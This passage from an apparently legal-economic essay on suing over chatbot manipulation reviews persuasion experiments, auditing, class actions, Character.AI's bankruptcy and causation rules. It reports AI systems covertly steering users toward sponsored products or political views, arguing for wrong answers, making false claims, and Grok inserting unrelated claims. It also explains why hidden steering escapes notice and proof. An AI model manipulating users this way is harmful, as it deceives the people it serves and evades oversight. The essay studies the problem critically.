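The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

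The models persuaded people mostly by supplying information. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The researchers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were also the least accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information.

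False claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Most of the 9.4 points therefore can't count as manipulation without further evidence about what the model told each person. Checking whether the claims were accurate would not be enough to rule manipulation out. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

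Effects on voters' choice of candidate are smaller, at least in the United States. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans rate Kamala Harris against Donald Trump before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for one of them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports an average shift of two to three points on a 100-point scale, with about a third of it left after a month. In Canada and Poland, people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Most of the claims the researchers checked were true, though chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so these are the effects of open advocacy.

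To measure harm directly, an experiment needs questions with right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People working alone got 70.2% right, compared with 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, lowered accuracy by about half as much when they argued for wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the comparison with humans is weak evidence about current ones.

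Claude's two results average 68.8%, close to the 70.2% that people achieved alone. Anyone who checked only how often Claude's users were right would have found almost nothing wrong. A chatbot that gives good advice on most subjects but bad advice on the one that earns its owner money could look just as harmless in overall customer outcomes.

Some of Liu's participants did notice that Claude was misleading them. When people stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed Claude afterwards fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. But they needed to know the answer already to notice the error, and a customer who knew how much risk she should take wouldn't have needed the chatbot's advice.

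By 2026, AI systems were better persuaders than trained humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared them with elite debaters, including four world champions, in conversations about British policy. People who talked with an AI system moved about 14 points more than people who had chatted about a non-political topic, while people who talked with a debater moved about 8 points more. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

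This fading offers limited protection, because a person can act on a belief before it fades. In the same study, an AI system raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence for every £1 participants had available, compared with a non-persuasive chat. About four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect on a new decision to donate, but participants had already given the original money away. If the savings customer's enthusiasm for the fund wears off after a few months, she may wonder why she bought it, which could help her notice the manipulation. But she will still own the fund, and a test of her opinions will detect less and less of the chatbot's influence.

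### Whether hidden persuasion is weak persuasion

All these experiments put people in a conversation about the subject being tested. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during conversations about other subjects. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. In the first four weeks, participants got used to it through set tasks such as planning trips, and in a side test some people's chatbots gave a favourable view of social media. For the next eight weeks, participants chose their own subjects, while some of their chatbots looked for natural openings to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. At the end, some of those who had used an ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

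Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, stealth persuasion would have shifted roughly 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

The stealth chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

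The chatbot's users also became slightly suspicious. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them than ordinary users did, and they were less willing to keep using it. A survey can detect a difference that small, but it doesn't mean that any particular user had worked out what the chatbot was doing. People did recognize the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them, and the difference there was about twelve times as large.

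In politics, persuasion strong enough to matter seems to be easy to notice. If that were true everywhere, the low chance of noticing manipulation would be less worrying, because the manipulation that victims missed would do little damage.

This reassuring result probably doesn't hold for shopping or finance. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to hide the sales pitch, the share of people choosing sponsored books fell by a third, to 40.7%, but it was still nearly double the share among people using a search engine. Those customers had come to choose a book, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for a chance to promote one. The savings customer likewise asks about her savings in her first message. She may also have no settled view of the two funds, whereas the voters in Velez's experiment started with opinions that the chatbot had to reverse. The result therefore applies best to a general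 assistant that pushes a political cause, and much less to a specialised one that sells something.

### What a trial can detect and a victim can't

Suppose that without the savings app's chatbot, customers' willingness to buy the risky fund averages 50 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25, so about two-thirds of their ratings fall between 25 and 75. Suppose the chatbot raises that average by 3 points, about what Lin and colleagues found for American voters.

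An investigator couldn't tell from one customer's rating whether the chatbot had influenced it, because a score of 53 is ordinary even for someone who has never used the app. If the investigator picked one customer who had talked to the chatbot and one who hadn't, the first would be the keener of the two only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

A trial can find the effect by averaging over many people. The number needed in each of two equal groups is approximately

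n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Here d is 3/25, or 0.12, and n comes to about 1,090. Because d is squared, an effect a third as large needs nine times as many people.

| Effect | Size in standard deviations | People needed per group |
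|---|---|---|
| One open conversation, as measured by Velez and colleagues | 0.36 | 120 |
| The 3-point shift in the savings example | 0.12 | 1,090 |
| The same shift once two-thirds of it has faded | 0.04 | 9,800 |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion, as measured by Velez and colleagues | 0.034 | 13,600 |

Researchers need fewer people if they measure opinions beforehand, because they can then subtract most of the differences that already existed between people. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the savings trial needs only about 390 people per group. Velez and colleagues used this method to detect their stealth effect with 2,566 people, and even then the effect only just passed the usual statistical test. An investigator who arrives after a complaint cannot take the earlier measurement, and so needs the larger numbers.

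The trial would still not identify a victim. Suppose that customers buy the fund whenever their rating is above 50 and that ratings follow a bell curve. Without the chatbot, 500 of every 1,000 customers would buy, and with it about 548 would. A good trial could establish beyond serious doubt that the chatbot added about 48 sales per 1,000 customers. But those 48 buyers look just like the other 500, and they can't tell which group they are in any better than anyone else can.

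The average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed among customers. A 3-point shift could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one customer in ten moved by 30 points and the rest didn't move. The second case would have fewer victims, but they would be more seriously affected and might be more likely to notice. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to find out which kinds of customer moved most, which requires even larger samples.

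This result is awkward for liability because the first factor of q depends on what individual victims know, and it can be close to zero even when the harm to customers as a group is well established. The company is also best able to establish that harm. Velez and colleagues had to build a chatbot and recruit thousands of people, whereas a company can randomly assign customers to one of two versions of an instruction to its chatbot and compare sales. Many firms already test their websites this way. A company could therefore know to within a percentage point how much its chatbot steers people while none of its customers suspects anything.

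### Logs, audits and incident reports

AI manipulation should probably be easier to trace than older kinds. A salesman's pitch usually leaves no record, and a television advertisement leaves no record of who watched it or what they thought of it, but a chatbot's operator can store the whole conversation. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot tells people, so outsiders could catch it by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in its answers.

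The experiment's figures suggest that auditing would work quite well. If a slanted passage turns up in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, an auditor who holds 100 conversations has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one. The average user in the experiment saw only two or three slanted passages in eight weeks, mixed in with everything else. An auditor can also compare many conversations and see patterns that no single user could.

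Investigators can also use logs to rerun a chatbot's conversations under different instructions, which they can't do with a human persuader. Velez and colleagues replayed real conversations from the first four weeks under the persuasive instruction to see how often the chatbot would have brought up basic income. An investigator could do the reverse with the savings customer's log, removing the instruction to favour the risky fund and running her questions again. If the chatbot then recommended cash, that would be strong evidence that the instruction had changed the advice, but it would not show what she would have done with the better advice.

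These methods have found less than one might hope, partly because outsiders lack access to the systems' objectives, constraints and logs. Salvi and colleagues point out that this makes conversational systems hard to audit. Questioning the chatbot directly is a partial substitute, but an auditor's new account may not be treated like a real customer's. In Velez's experiment, the chatbot argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. An audit for overall slant could have missed much of this because the two directions partly cancel out. An auditor would also have to guess the subject, since checking for bias about immigration would have revealed nothing about basic income.

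Companies can monitor their own logs without these handicaps. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that sorted 250,000 American conversations by topic while protecting users' privacy. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Companies can use this kind of analysis to measure how often opportunities for manipulation arise, and could use a similar one to search for false deadlines or appeals to guilt. But the savings company wrote the instruction to favour its own fund, so it has little reason to look for the consequences unless someone requires it to.

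A more basic limitation of incident reports is that somebody must notice an incident to report it. Liu and colleagues mention a collection of more than 3,000 reports of harm from AI, including deepfakes, cyberattacks and assistance with suicide. Those harms are mostly visible. A database like this is useful for learning how visible harms happen, but a low count of manipulation cases in it would be weak evidence that manipulation is rare.

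The known cases fit this pattern. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. Had Grok made them only when users asked about South Africa, each reply would have looked like an ordinary, if opinionated, answer. The case of Schwab's robo-adviser was less conspicuous, but the SEC could point to the company's own analyses, which no client would have seen. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but those reports don't show how many people changed their minds.

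Discovered cases are thus a biased sample. They include cases where the manipulation was clumsy, the victim was visible or an investigator happened to read the records. The experiments show that less noticeable steering is possible and, at least in shopping, effective, but how often companies do it is unknown.

Better monitoring would mostly help regulators and researchers notice manipulation, but for a lawsuit the victim has to notice it. A law could require a company to tell affected customers when an audit finds that its chatbot gave slanted advice, much as carmakers write to owners about a faulty brake. That could raise the first factor of q from a quarter or less to nearly one. But while a driver can have the brake inspected, the savings customer would learn only that the chatbot had tried to steer her. She would still have to decide whether $13,000 was worth a lawsuit over a decision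 she might have made anyway.

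## Many small losses and companies that cannot pay

Suppose the savings customer does find out what the chatbot did. She has lost about $13,300, and suing makes financial sense only if that sum, multiplied by her chance of winning, exceeds what the suit will cost her. If she has an even chance, her claim is worth about $6,700, which would pay for 22 hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. In the United States she would normally have to pay that lawyer even if she won. A lawyer who worked for a third of the winnings could expect about $2,200, enough for seven hours' work, which would cover little of what's needed if the company contests the case. Small-claims courts are cheaper, but many states set their limits below her loss.

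Her claim is at least near the borderline. Suppose instead that a shopping assistant gets each of its 10 million users to overpay by $8, for a total loss of $80 million. If one suit costs $5,000, even a user who was certain to win would spend $5,000 to recover $8. So nobody sues, and the probability of suit, q, is zero even if every user has noticed. Individual suits would also be wasteful, because 10 million of them would cost $50 billion. The company keeps the $80 million and has no financial reason to spend even $1 million on fixing the assistant.

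Lawmakers can make small claims more attractive. Abelkop (2014), in *Tort Law as an Environmental Policy Instrument*, recommends that they consider awarding enhanced damages and making defendants pay plaintiffs' legal fees. But free legal help won't persuade many people to spend an afternoon recovering $8. More might do it for a fixed sum per violation, such as the $500 that US law allows for some unwanted phone calls. If all 10 million users claimed $500, though, the company would owe $5 billion, more than 60 times the harm.

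### Pooling the claims

One suit on behalf of everyone works much better. If it costs $5 million, that is 50 cents per user.

Pooling also helps people who never noticed the harm. In a US class action for damages, everyone who fits the class description normally belongs to the class unless they opt out, so a single observant user can represent the rest. If only one user in 100,000 noticed the overcharging, there would still be 100 possible plaintiffs. The earlier illustration, in which class actions raised q from 0.05 to 0.125, included only victims who had noticed. A class that included the others could raise q to 0.5, because only the difficulty of proving causation would still reduce it.

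That depends on a judge allowing the class. Under the federal rules, the questions its members share must outweigh the questions particular to each member. This is easy to show if the assistant added $8 to every price, but much harder if it used a different argument to talk each user into a more expensive product. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion, largely because local managers made those decisions at their own discretion. A company could similarly argue that its assistant varied what it said in every conversation.

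The users can reply, fairly convincingly, that every conversation followed the same written instruction. A court can read the instruction, and an expert can rerun the conversations without it. This evidence could prove that the company tried to steer everyone, but not who lost money as a result. In the earlier savings illustration, 500 of every 548 people who bought the risky fund would have bought it anyway, so a class of all buyers would consist mostly of people the chatbot hadn't harmed.

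The court also has to know who belongs to the class. Account records usually show this, unless people used the chatbot without logging in or the company has deleted its logs.

Members of a class action must also have suffered a loss that the court recognises. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this, the ones whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses. By the same reasoning, process harm alone probably won't support a damages claim in federal court, so users who resisted a manipulative sales pitch would struggle to sue there.

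A contract can block a class action even when the claims are well suited to one. Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and forbid them to bring claims as a group. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over about $30 in sales tax they had paid on a phone advertised as free. California's courts would not enforce this kind of ban on group claims, but the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode California's rule. Under such a clause, someone who has lost $8 will usually drop the claim rather than pursue it alone.

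Lawyers have responded to arbitration clauses that bar class actions by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. The company often has to pay a fee for each, and Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 demands. But the lawyers must sign up every client separately, so this doesn't help users who never noticed they were harmed.

The European Union relies more on organisations than on individual plaintiffs. A 2020 directive lets approved bodies, typically consumer associations, sue over breaches of listed EU laws, which now include the AI Act. A body that only asks a court to stop a practice need not prove that any consumer lost money, so individually tailored conversations are much less of an obstacle. To get compensation, it must still establish who is entitled to the money. Member states may also require consumers to opt in, and few will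 do so to recover $8, especially if they don't know they lost it.

Public authorities avoid most of these obstacles. A state attorney general doesn't need a judge to approve a class. Customers' arbitration agreements also don't bind an agency that never signed them, as the Supreme Court held in 2002 in an employment discrimination case. An agency can also investigate before anyone complains. Schwab's clients got money through the SEC after a judge had dismissed their own suit.

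Authorities can also defend interests that hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to protect. In November 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI was preparing to auction its business, including users' private conversations, and 42 attorneys general objected in court. An ordinary user who wanted to object would have had to fight a bankruptcy case over old chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

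However, authorities have limited staff and can pursue only a few of the cases they hear about. They also can't always recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the usual way that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, obtained refunds. A company that expects to be ordered to stop, but not to have to pay, may still find it profitable to overcharge people until the order arrives.

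### Losses to people who never used the system

Manipulation can also hurt people who never talked to a chatbot. A fraudster may use a chatbot to write to a pensioner. A travel assistant that steers customers to its sponsors takes bookings away from an independent hotel.

Victims who didn't use the AI themselves never accepted the terms of service, so no arbitration clause stops them from suing in court. But they aren't in the company's account records, and they can't read the conversations that harmed them. Courts are also often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's purely financial loss.

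The hotel is better placed to sue than the pensioner. It may have lost thousands of bookings, so its claim could be worth a lawsuit even if each traveller's isn't, and US law allows businesses to sue over false advertising that costs them sales. Competitors could therefore bring some of the cases that consumers don't, at least where the chatbot told travellers something false. But they have no reason to object when every company in the market manipulates its customers in the same way.

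### Harm with no plaintiff

Liability is even harder to apply to elections. Suppose a company's chatbot secretly favours one side in a referendum and changes 1% of 5 million votes, about the share that Velez and colleagues estimated for eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Those 50,000 votes could reverse a close result. This would seriously harm citizens, but it would be hard to find one who could sue. The people whose votes changed still voted as they wanted to on the day, and the other voters' loss of a fair referendum is one that every citizen shares.

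US federal courts generally turn away a plaintiff whose only complaint is one that all citizens share, because they require an injury that affects the plaintiff in particular. Adding more victims doesn't make the complaint more particular to any of them.

The old law of public nuisance, which covers interference with public health and comfort, has the same gap. A private person can sue under it only if their loss differs in kind from the rest of the community's, as Dewees (1992) explains in *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation*. Governments can sue on everyone's behalf but rarely do, so Dewees concludes that the doctrine has little effect.

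If the vote had been for an office, the losing candidate would come closest to having a personal injury. But candidates who challenge an election usually face a short deadline and seek a recount or a new vote rather than damages from a software company. Even a court willing to award damages would have no obvious way to calculate them for a distorted result.

In the economic model, h can be very large here while q is zero, so multiplying damages cannot make up for the missing lawsuits. The remaining options are to leave the harm alone or to empower a public body to act against it, under a law that defines the forbidden conduct without reference to anyone's loss.

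### How far manipulation resembles pollution

Pollution is the standard example of harm that is too scattered and too slow for lawsuits to handle well. A factory's smoke may do a little damage to each of a million people and make some of them ill decades later. According to Dewees, someone who sues must prove that they were harmed, that a specific pollutant caused the harm, that the defendant discharges that type of pollutant, and that the pollutant that harmed them came from this defendant. In most pollution cases, at least one of these is too hard to prove.

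The exceptions tend to be large, isolated plants that cause a distinctive kind of damage. Dewees points out that regulators are especially likely to have noticed those plants already, so liability is least needed in the cases where it works best. The same is probably true of chatbots. A teenager's death can lead to both a lawsuit and an official investigation, whereas an $8 overcharge is likely to lead to neither.

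Victims of chatbots have one advantage over people made ill by factory pollution. They usually know which company they dealt with, and the company may have a record of every word, whereas the particles in a patient's lungs do not show which factory emitted them.

Harm from AI persuasion is harder to study than harm from pollution. A toxin has much the same effect on people in different places, so one agency can investigate it once and apply the findings to many factories, which is a large part of the case for regulating pollution centrally. Findings about one chatbot app may not hold for another, because chatbots differ with their instructions and with each new version of the model, and they adapt to the person they are talking to.

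A long deadline for bringing claims would help victims of manipulation less than it helps cancer patients. A cancer that takes 20 years to appear is visible when it does, but evidence of manipulation weakens over time as the effects fade and memories change.

Finally, a chatbot's users have a contract with the company, unlike a factory's neighbours. The contract makes users easier to find and compensate, but it also lets the company include an arbitration clause that stops them from suing. Non-users, such as the defrauded pensioner, are more like the factory's neighbours.

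Disclosure rules are one part of pollution law worth copying. From the mid-1980s, US law required plants to tell public officials about hazardous chemicals they held or released, which Dewees expected to help some victims prove causation. The equivalent for chatbots would be a duty to disclose commercial instructions, such as an order to favour one fund. Users would learn of the steering, and their lawyers would have a document that applied to the whole class. This fits Abelkop's view that lawsuits in environmental law rarely work well alone but are a useful addition to regulation.

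### Character.AI and the limits of a company's assets

A class action can succeed in court and still recover much less than its members lost. If the company that owns the shopping assistant has $30 million in assets, users can get back at most $30 million of the $80 million they lost, before legal fees. The company is judgment-proof because the harm exceeds its assets.

Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI characters mostly created by other users, lost most of its value in about three years. It was valued at more than $1 billion in March 2023, according to Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal with the company and rehired its two founders, who had left Google to start it. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, describes the deal as an unusual kind of acquisition,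 in which Google hired away the founders and licensed the company's technology. Weeks after the deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Google and the founders over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families sued after her. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

Character.AI's bankruptcy had causes other than the lawsuits, which were probably not the main one. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs. Some of the figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company spent $56.1 million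 on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, so computing alone cost more than the company took in.

At the auction, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won with a $20 million bid, mainly for a licence to some of the technology, according to Character.ai's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids total about $52 million, roughly 5% of the 2023 valuation. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8, so the money was still not certain at the start of the month.

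People with claims against Character.AI will have to compete with its other creditors for the $52 million. The company had more than $50 million of debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid first from that collateral, and the costs of the case are also paid before ordinary creditors. Bereaved families usually rank alongside unpaid suppliers and share whatever is left in proportion to their claims.

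Suppose a failed company has $20 million left to cover $50 million of ordinary debts and $100 million of damages claims. Everyone would get about 13 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million claim would receive about $1.3 million.

The families probably can't turn to the new owner for the rest. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that Smirks and Pangs' opening offer included taking over some liabilities. However, buyers usually choose the ones they need to keep the business running. The platform can therefore carry on with most of its users while the lawsuits stay with the old company.

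That leaves any liability insurance and the other defendants. Google could pay far more than Character.AI, if a court held it responsible. Garcia's case won't answer that question because the parties settled. (Jones reports that the case was settled and dismissed in October 2026, while Dupré dates the settlement to 2025.)

In these cases, unlike the $8 overcharge, the families knew they had suffered a terrible loss, and the potential damages were large enough to attract lawyers, so the first two steps towards a successful claim were relatively easy. The obstacle was the company's limited assets. A claimant can collect only from what the company has when it has to pay, which may be much less than it had when it did the harm. A start-up that expects to be either rich or bankrupt by then has good reason to ignore some of the risk.

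This problem is much smaller for the largest developers. Bot Mutiny summarises Koebler's argument that many AI companies have costs like Character.AI's, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, while Google and Meta can draw on advertising revenue. An $80 million judgment would be about 3% of what Google committed to the Character.AI deal alone. Ordinary consumer losses are well within such a company's y, so whether liability deters it depends almost entirely on q. Only a very large harm would exceed its assets, though a developer that depends on investors could become much poorer if they lost confidence.

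The large developer may not owe the money, however. The savings company could be a start-up that has $2 million in the bank and rents its model from a developer worth billions. If only the start-up is liable, claims from about 150 customers with losses like hers would use up its money. Making the developer share the liability would ensure that customers could be paid, but the developer would be paying for an instruction it may never have seen.

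## Proving that an AI system caused a decision

Even if the savings customer notices what the chatbot did and finds a lawyer willing to sue, she still has to prove that the chatbot caused her loss. In the earlier illustration, people who sue had an even chance of proving this, but someone in her position would have a lower chance.

### What a claimant must prove

Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Legal causation, which American lawyers usually call proximate cause, means that the conduct and the harm are connected closely enough to justify holding the defendant liable. Courts often decide this by considering whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm.

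*Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000) illustrates the difference between a factual cause and a legal cause with an American case from 1899. A tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At a lower speed, the streetcar would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, so the speeding was a factual cause of the accident. But speeding doesn't make trees more likely to fall on streetcars, and the court did not treat it as the legal cause.

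Manipulation usually presents the opposite problem. A false deadline plainly makes hasty investments more likely, and the company can foresee them. But the customer can't easily show that she wouldn't have made the same investment without the deadline.

In cases about toxic substances, courts also distinguish general from specific causation. General causation means that the substance can cause this kind of harm in people. Specific causation means that it did so in the claimant. A study of thousands of smokers can establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but not that it caused a particular smoker's cancer.

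In most civil cases, the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. She recovers her whole loss if the probability is 51% and nothing if it is 49%.

### Harm that passes through a person's own choice

The savings customer lost money only because she decided to move it, whereas a kettle handle that snaps burns people regardless of what they decide. The company can argue that she had other reasons for buying the fund, such as a rising market or a brother-in-law's tip. It can also argue that her free choice broke the chain of legal causation, making her responsible for the loss.

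The argument from free choice is fairly weak here. Courts are most willing to find that a person's decision broke the chain of causation when the defendant had no reason to expect it, but a manipulator wants the victim to make exactly that decision. Fraud law has long allowed a buyer who relied on a seller's lie to recover if the lie was a substantial reason for the purchase, even if there were others. That rule would cover the false deadline, but probably not the remark about depending on her children, which is closer to a frightening prediction than a false statement of fact.

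Causation is harder to prove in suicide cases because American courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the causal chain. They made exceptions, for instance when the defendant had custody of the person or had caused the mental illness that led to the death. Families suing chatbot companies have to show that an exception applies or persuade the court that it is enough for the death to have been foreseeable.

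The argument that the customer had other reasons is much stronger, because people rarely act for one reason and can't know what they would have done without it. For purchases, general causation is easier to prove than specific causation. Randomised trials have shown that chatbots can change what people buy, but the customers a chatbot persuaded are hard to tell apart from those who would have bought anyway. For self-harm, the evidence is weaker on general causation and stronger on specific causation. Nobody could ethically run a trial to measure how often a chatbot's behaviour leads to suicide, but a family may have a long record of what the chatbot told someone in the days before their death.

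### What the 50% rule does to incentives

*Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) examines how a company behaves when courts can't always tell what caused an accident. In the basic example, an accident costs 1,000. The chance of an accident from natural causes is 10%, and a company's activity adds another 30 percentage points. The activity therefore causes expected losses of 300 and is socially desirable only if its benefits exceed that amount.

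In the version called Example 2b, one-fifth of the company's accidents and three-quarters of the natural ones have an ambiguous cause. Those shares give

company's ambiguous accidents: 1/5 × 30% = 6%

natural ambiguous accidents: 3/4 × 10% = 7.5%

The total chance of an ambiguous accident is therefore 13.5%, and the probability that the company caused any given one is 6/13.5, or about 44%. Because this is below half, the company never pays in an ambiguous case. It pays only for accidents that are clearly its own, which have a 24% chance of happening. Its expected liability is 240, so it will go ahead with an activity that brings it 250 in benefits and costs other people 300.

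Shavell's solution is proportional liability, under which the company pays the harm multiplied by the probability that it was the cause. It would pay about 444 in each ambiguous case. Such cases arise 13.5% of the time, so this adds 60 to its expected liability and brings the total back to 300.

The 50% rule can also make a company pay too much. In Example 2a, two-thirds of the company's accidents and half of the natural ones are ambiguous, and there is an 80% chance that the company caused any given ambiguous accident. It therefore pays for all of them, including the natural ones, and its expected liability is 350. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a company can be consistently above or below any threshold.

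The shortfall of 60 out of 300 in Example 2b is modest because four-fifths of the company's accidents are recognisably its own. Manipulation is seldom so easy to recognise. In the earlier savings illustration, the chatbot raised the number of buyers from 500 to 548 per 1,000 customers. If a court knew nothing else about a buyer, the probability that the chatbot caused the purchase would be 48/548, or about 9%. Every buyer would therefore lose in court, and the company would owe nothing, even if each buyer had lost $13,300 and the chatbot had caused about $638,000 of those losses per 1,000 customers.

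### Turning a rate into a probability

Courts and epidemiologists often make this kind of calculation with relative risk (RR), the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who weren't. Under certain assumptions, the probability that the exposure caused a given person's injury is

(RR − 1) / RR

Suppose an injury normally affects 10 in every 100,000 chatbot users, and one company's design raises the rate to 15. The relative risk is 1.5, so the probability of causation is 0.5/1.5, or one-third. The design has injured five in every 100,000 users, but all 15 injured users have the same one-third chance of being among those five, so none can meet the 50% standard. If the company has 100 million users, it has injured 5,000 people and can defeat every claim.

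The formula crosses 50% when the relative risk is 2. This table keeps the normal rate at 10 and varies the rate under the company's design. The last two columns give the company's total damages, counted in full injuries.

| Rate per 100,000 with the design | Probability of causation | Injuries caused by the design | Damages under the 50% rule | Damages under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
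| 11 | 9% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 33% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 19 | 47% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 21 | 52% | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| 30 | 67% | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Under the 50% rule, a company whose design causes 21 injuries has a strong reason to reduce that number to 19 but no financial reason to reduce it further.

The formula depends on several assumptions, which are easier to defend for a chemical than for a conversation. One is that chatbot users and non-users would otherwise have the same risk of self-harm. If distressed people talk to chatbots more than others do, chatbot users will have a higher rate of self-harm even if the chatbots are harmless, and anyone using the formula will wrongly attribute the excess to the chatbots.

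The formula also assumes that the design never protects anyone. Suppose the design prevents four of the ten injuries that would happen without it but causes nine new ones. The total is still 15, so the formula still gives one-third. But the design caused nine of the 15 injuries, or 60%, and each claimant should win. This matters for chatbots because the same product may talk some people out of harming themselves and encourage others to do so.

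A comparison can also miss a purchase that the chatbot caused to happen earlier. If the chatbot persuades people to buy tonight what they would have bought next year, a comparison covering two years may show no extra purchases, even though the chatbot caused tonight's purchases.

Finally, the formula gives an average probability, which may not fit a particular claimant. The savings customer is 63 and needs her money in two years. If 20% of customers like her would buy the risky fund without the chatbot and 50% would buy it after talking to the chatbot, the relative risk for her group is 2.5 and her probability of causation is 60%. She would win, even though the probability for the average buyer who used the same chatbot is only 9%. But she doesn't have the company's sales records, which are needed to calculate her group's probability.

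In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the persuasive chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices from 22.4% to 61.2%, a relative risk of 2.7. The probability that a person who picked a sponsored book after the sales pitch did so because of the chatbot is therefore about 63%. When the chatbot concealed its pitch, the share was 40.7%, which lowers the probability to about 45%. A company that hid the manipulation would make it less effective, but under a more-likely-than-not threshold it would win these cases instead of losing them.

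### Ways to change the rule

Proportional liability would make the savings company pay each of its 548 buyers about 9% of their loss, or roughly $1,165. The total would match the $638,000 of harm the chatbot caused. But hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $1,165, so unless the buyers can sue as a group, the reform would fix the third factor of q but make the second worse. The 48 buyers the chatbot harmed would also recover only about 9% of their losses, and most of the money would go to people it hadn't harmed.

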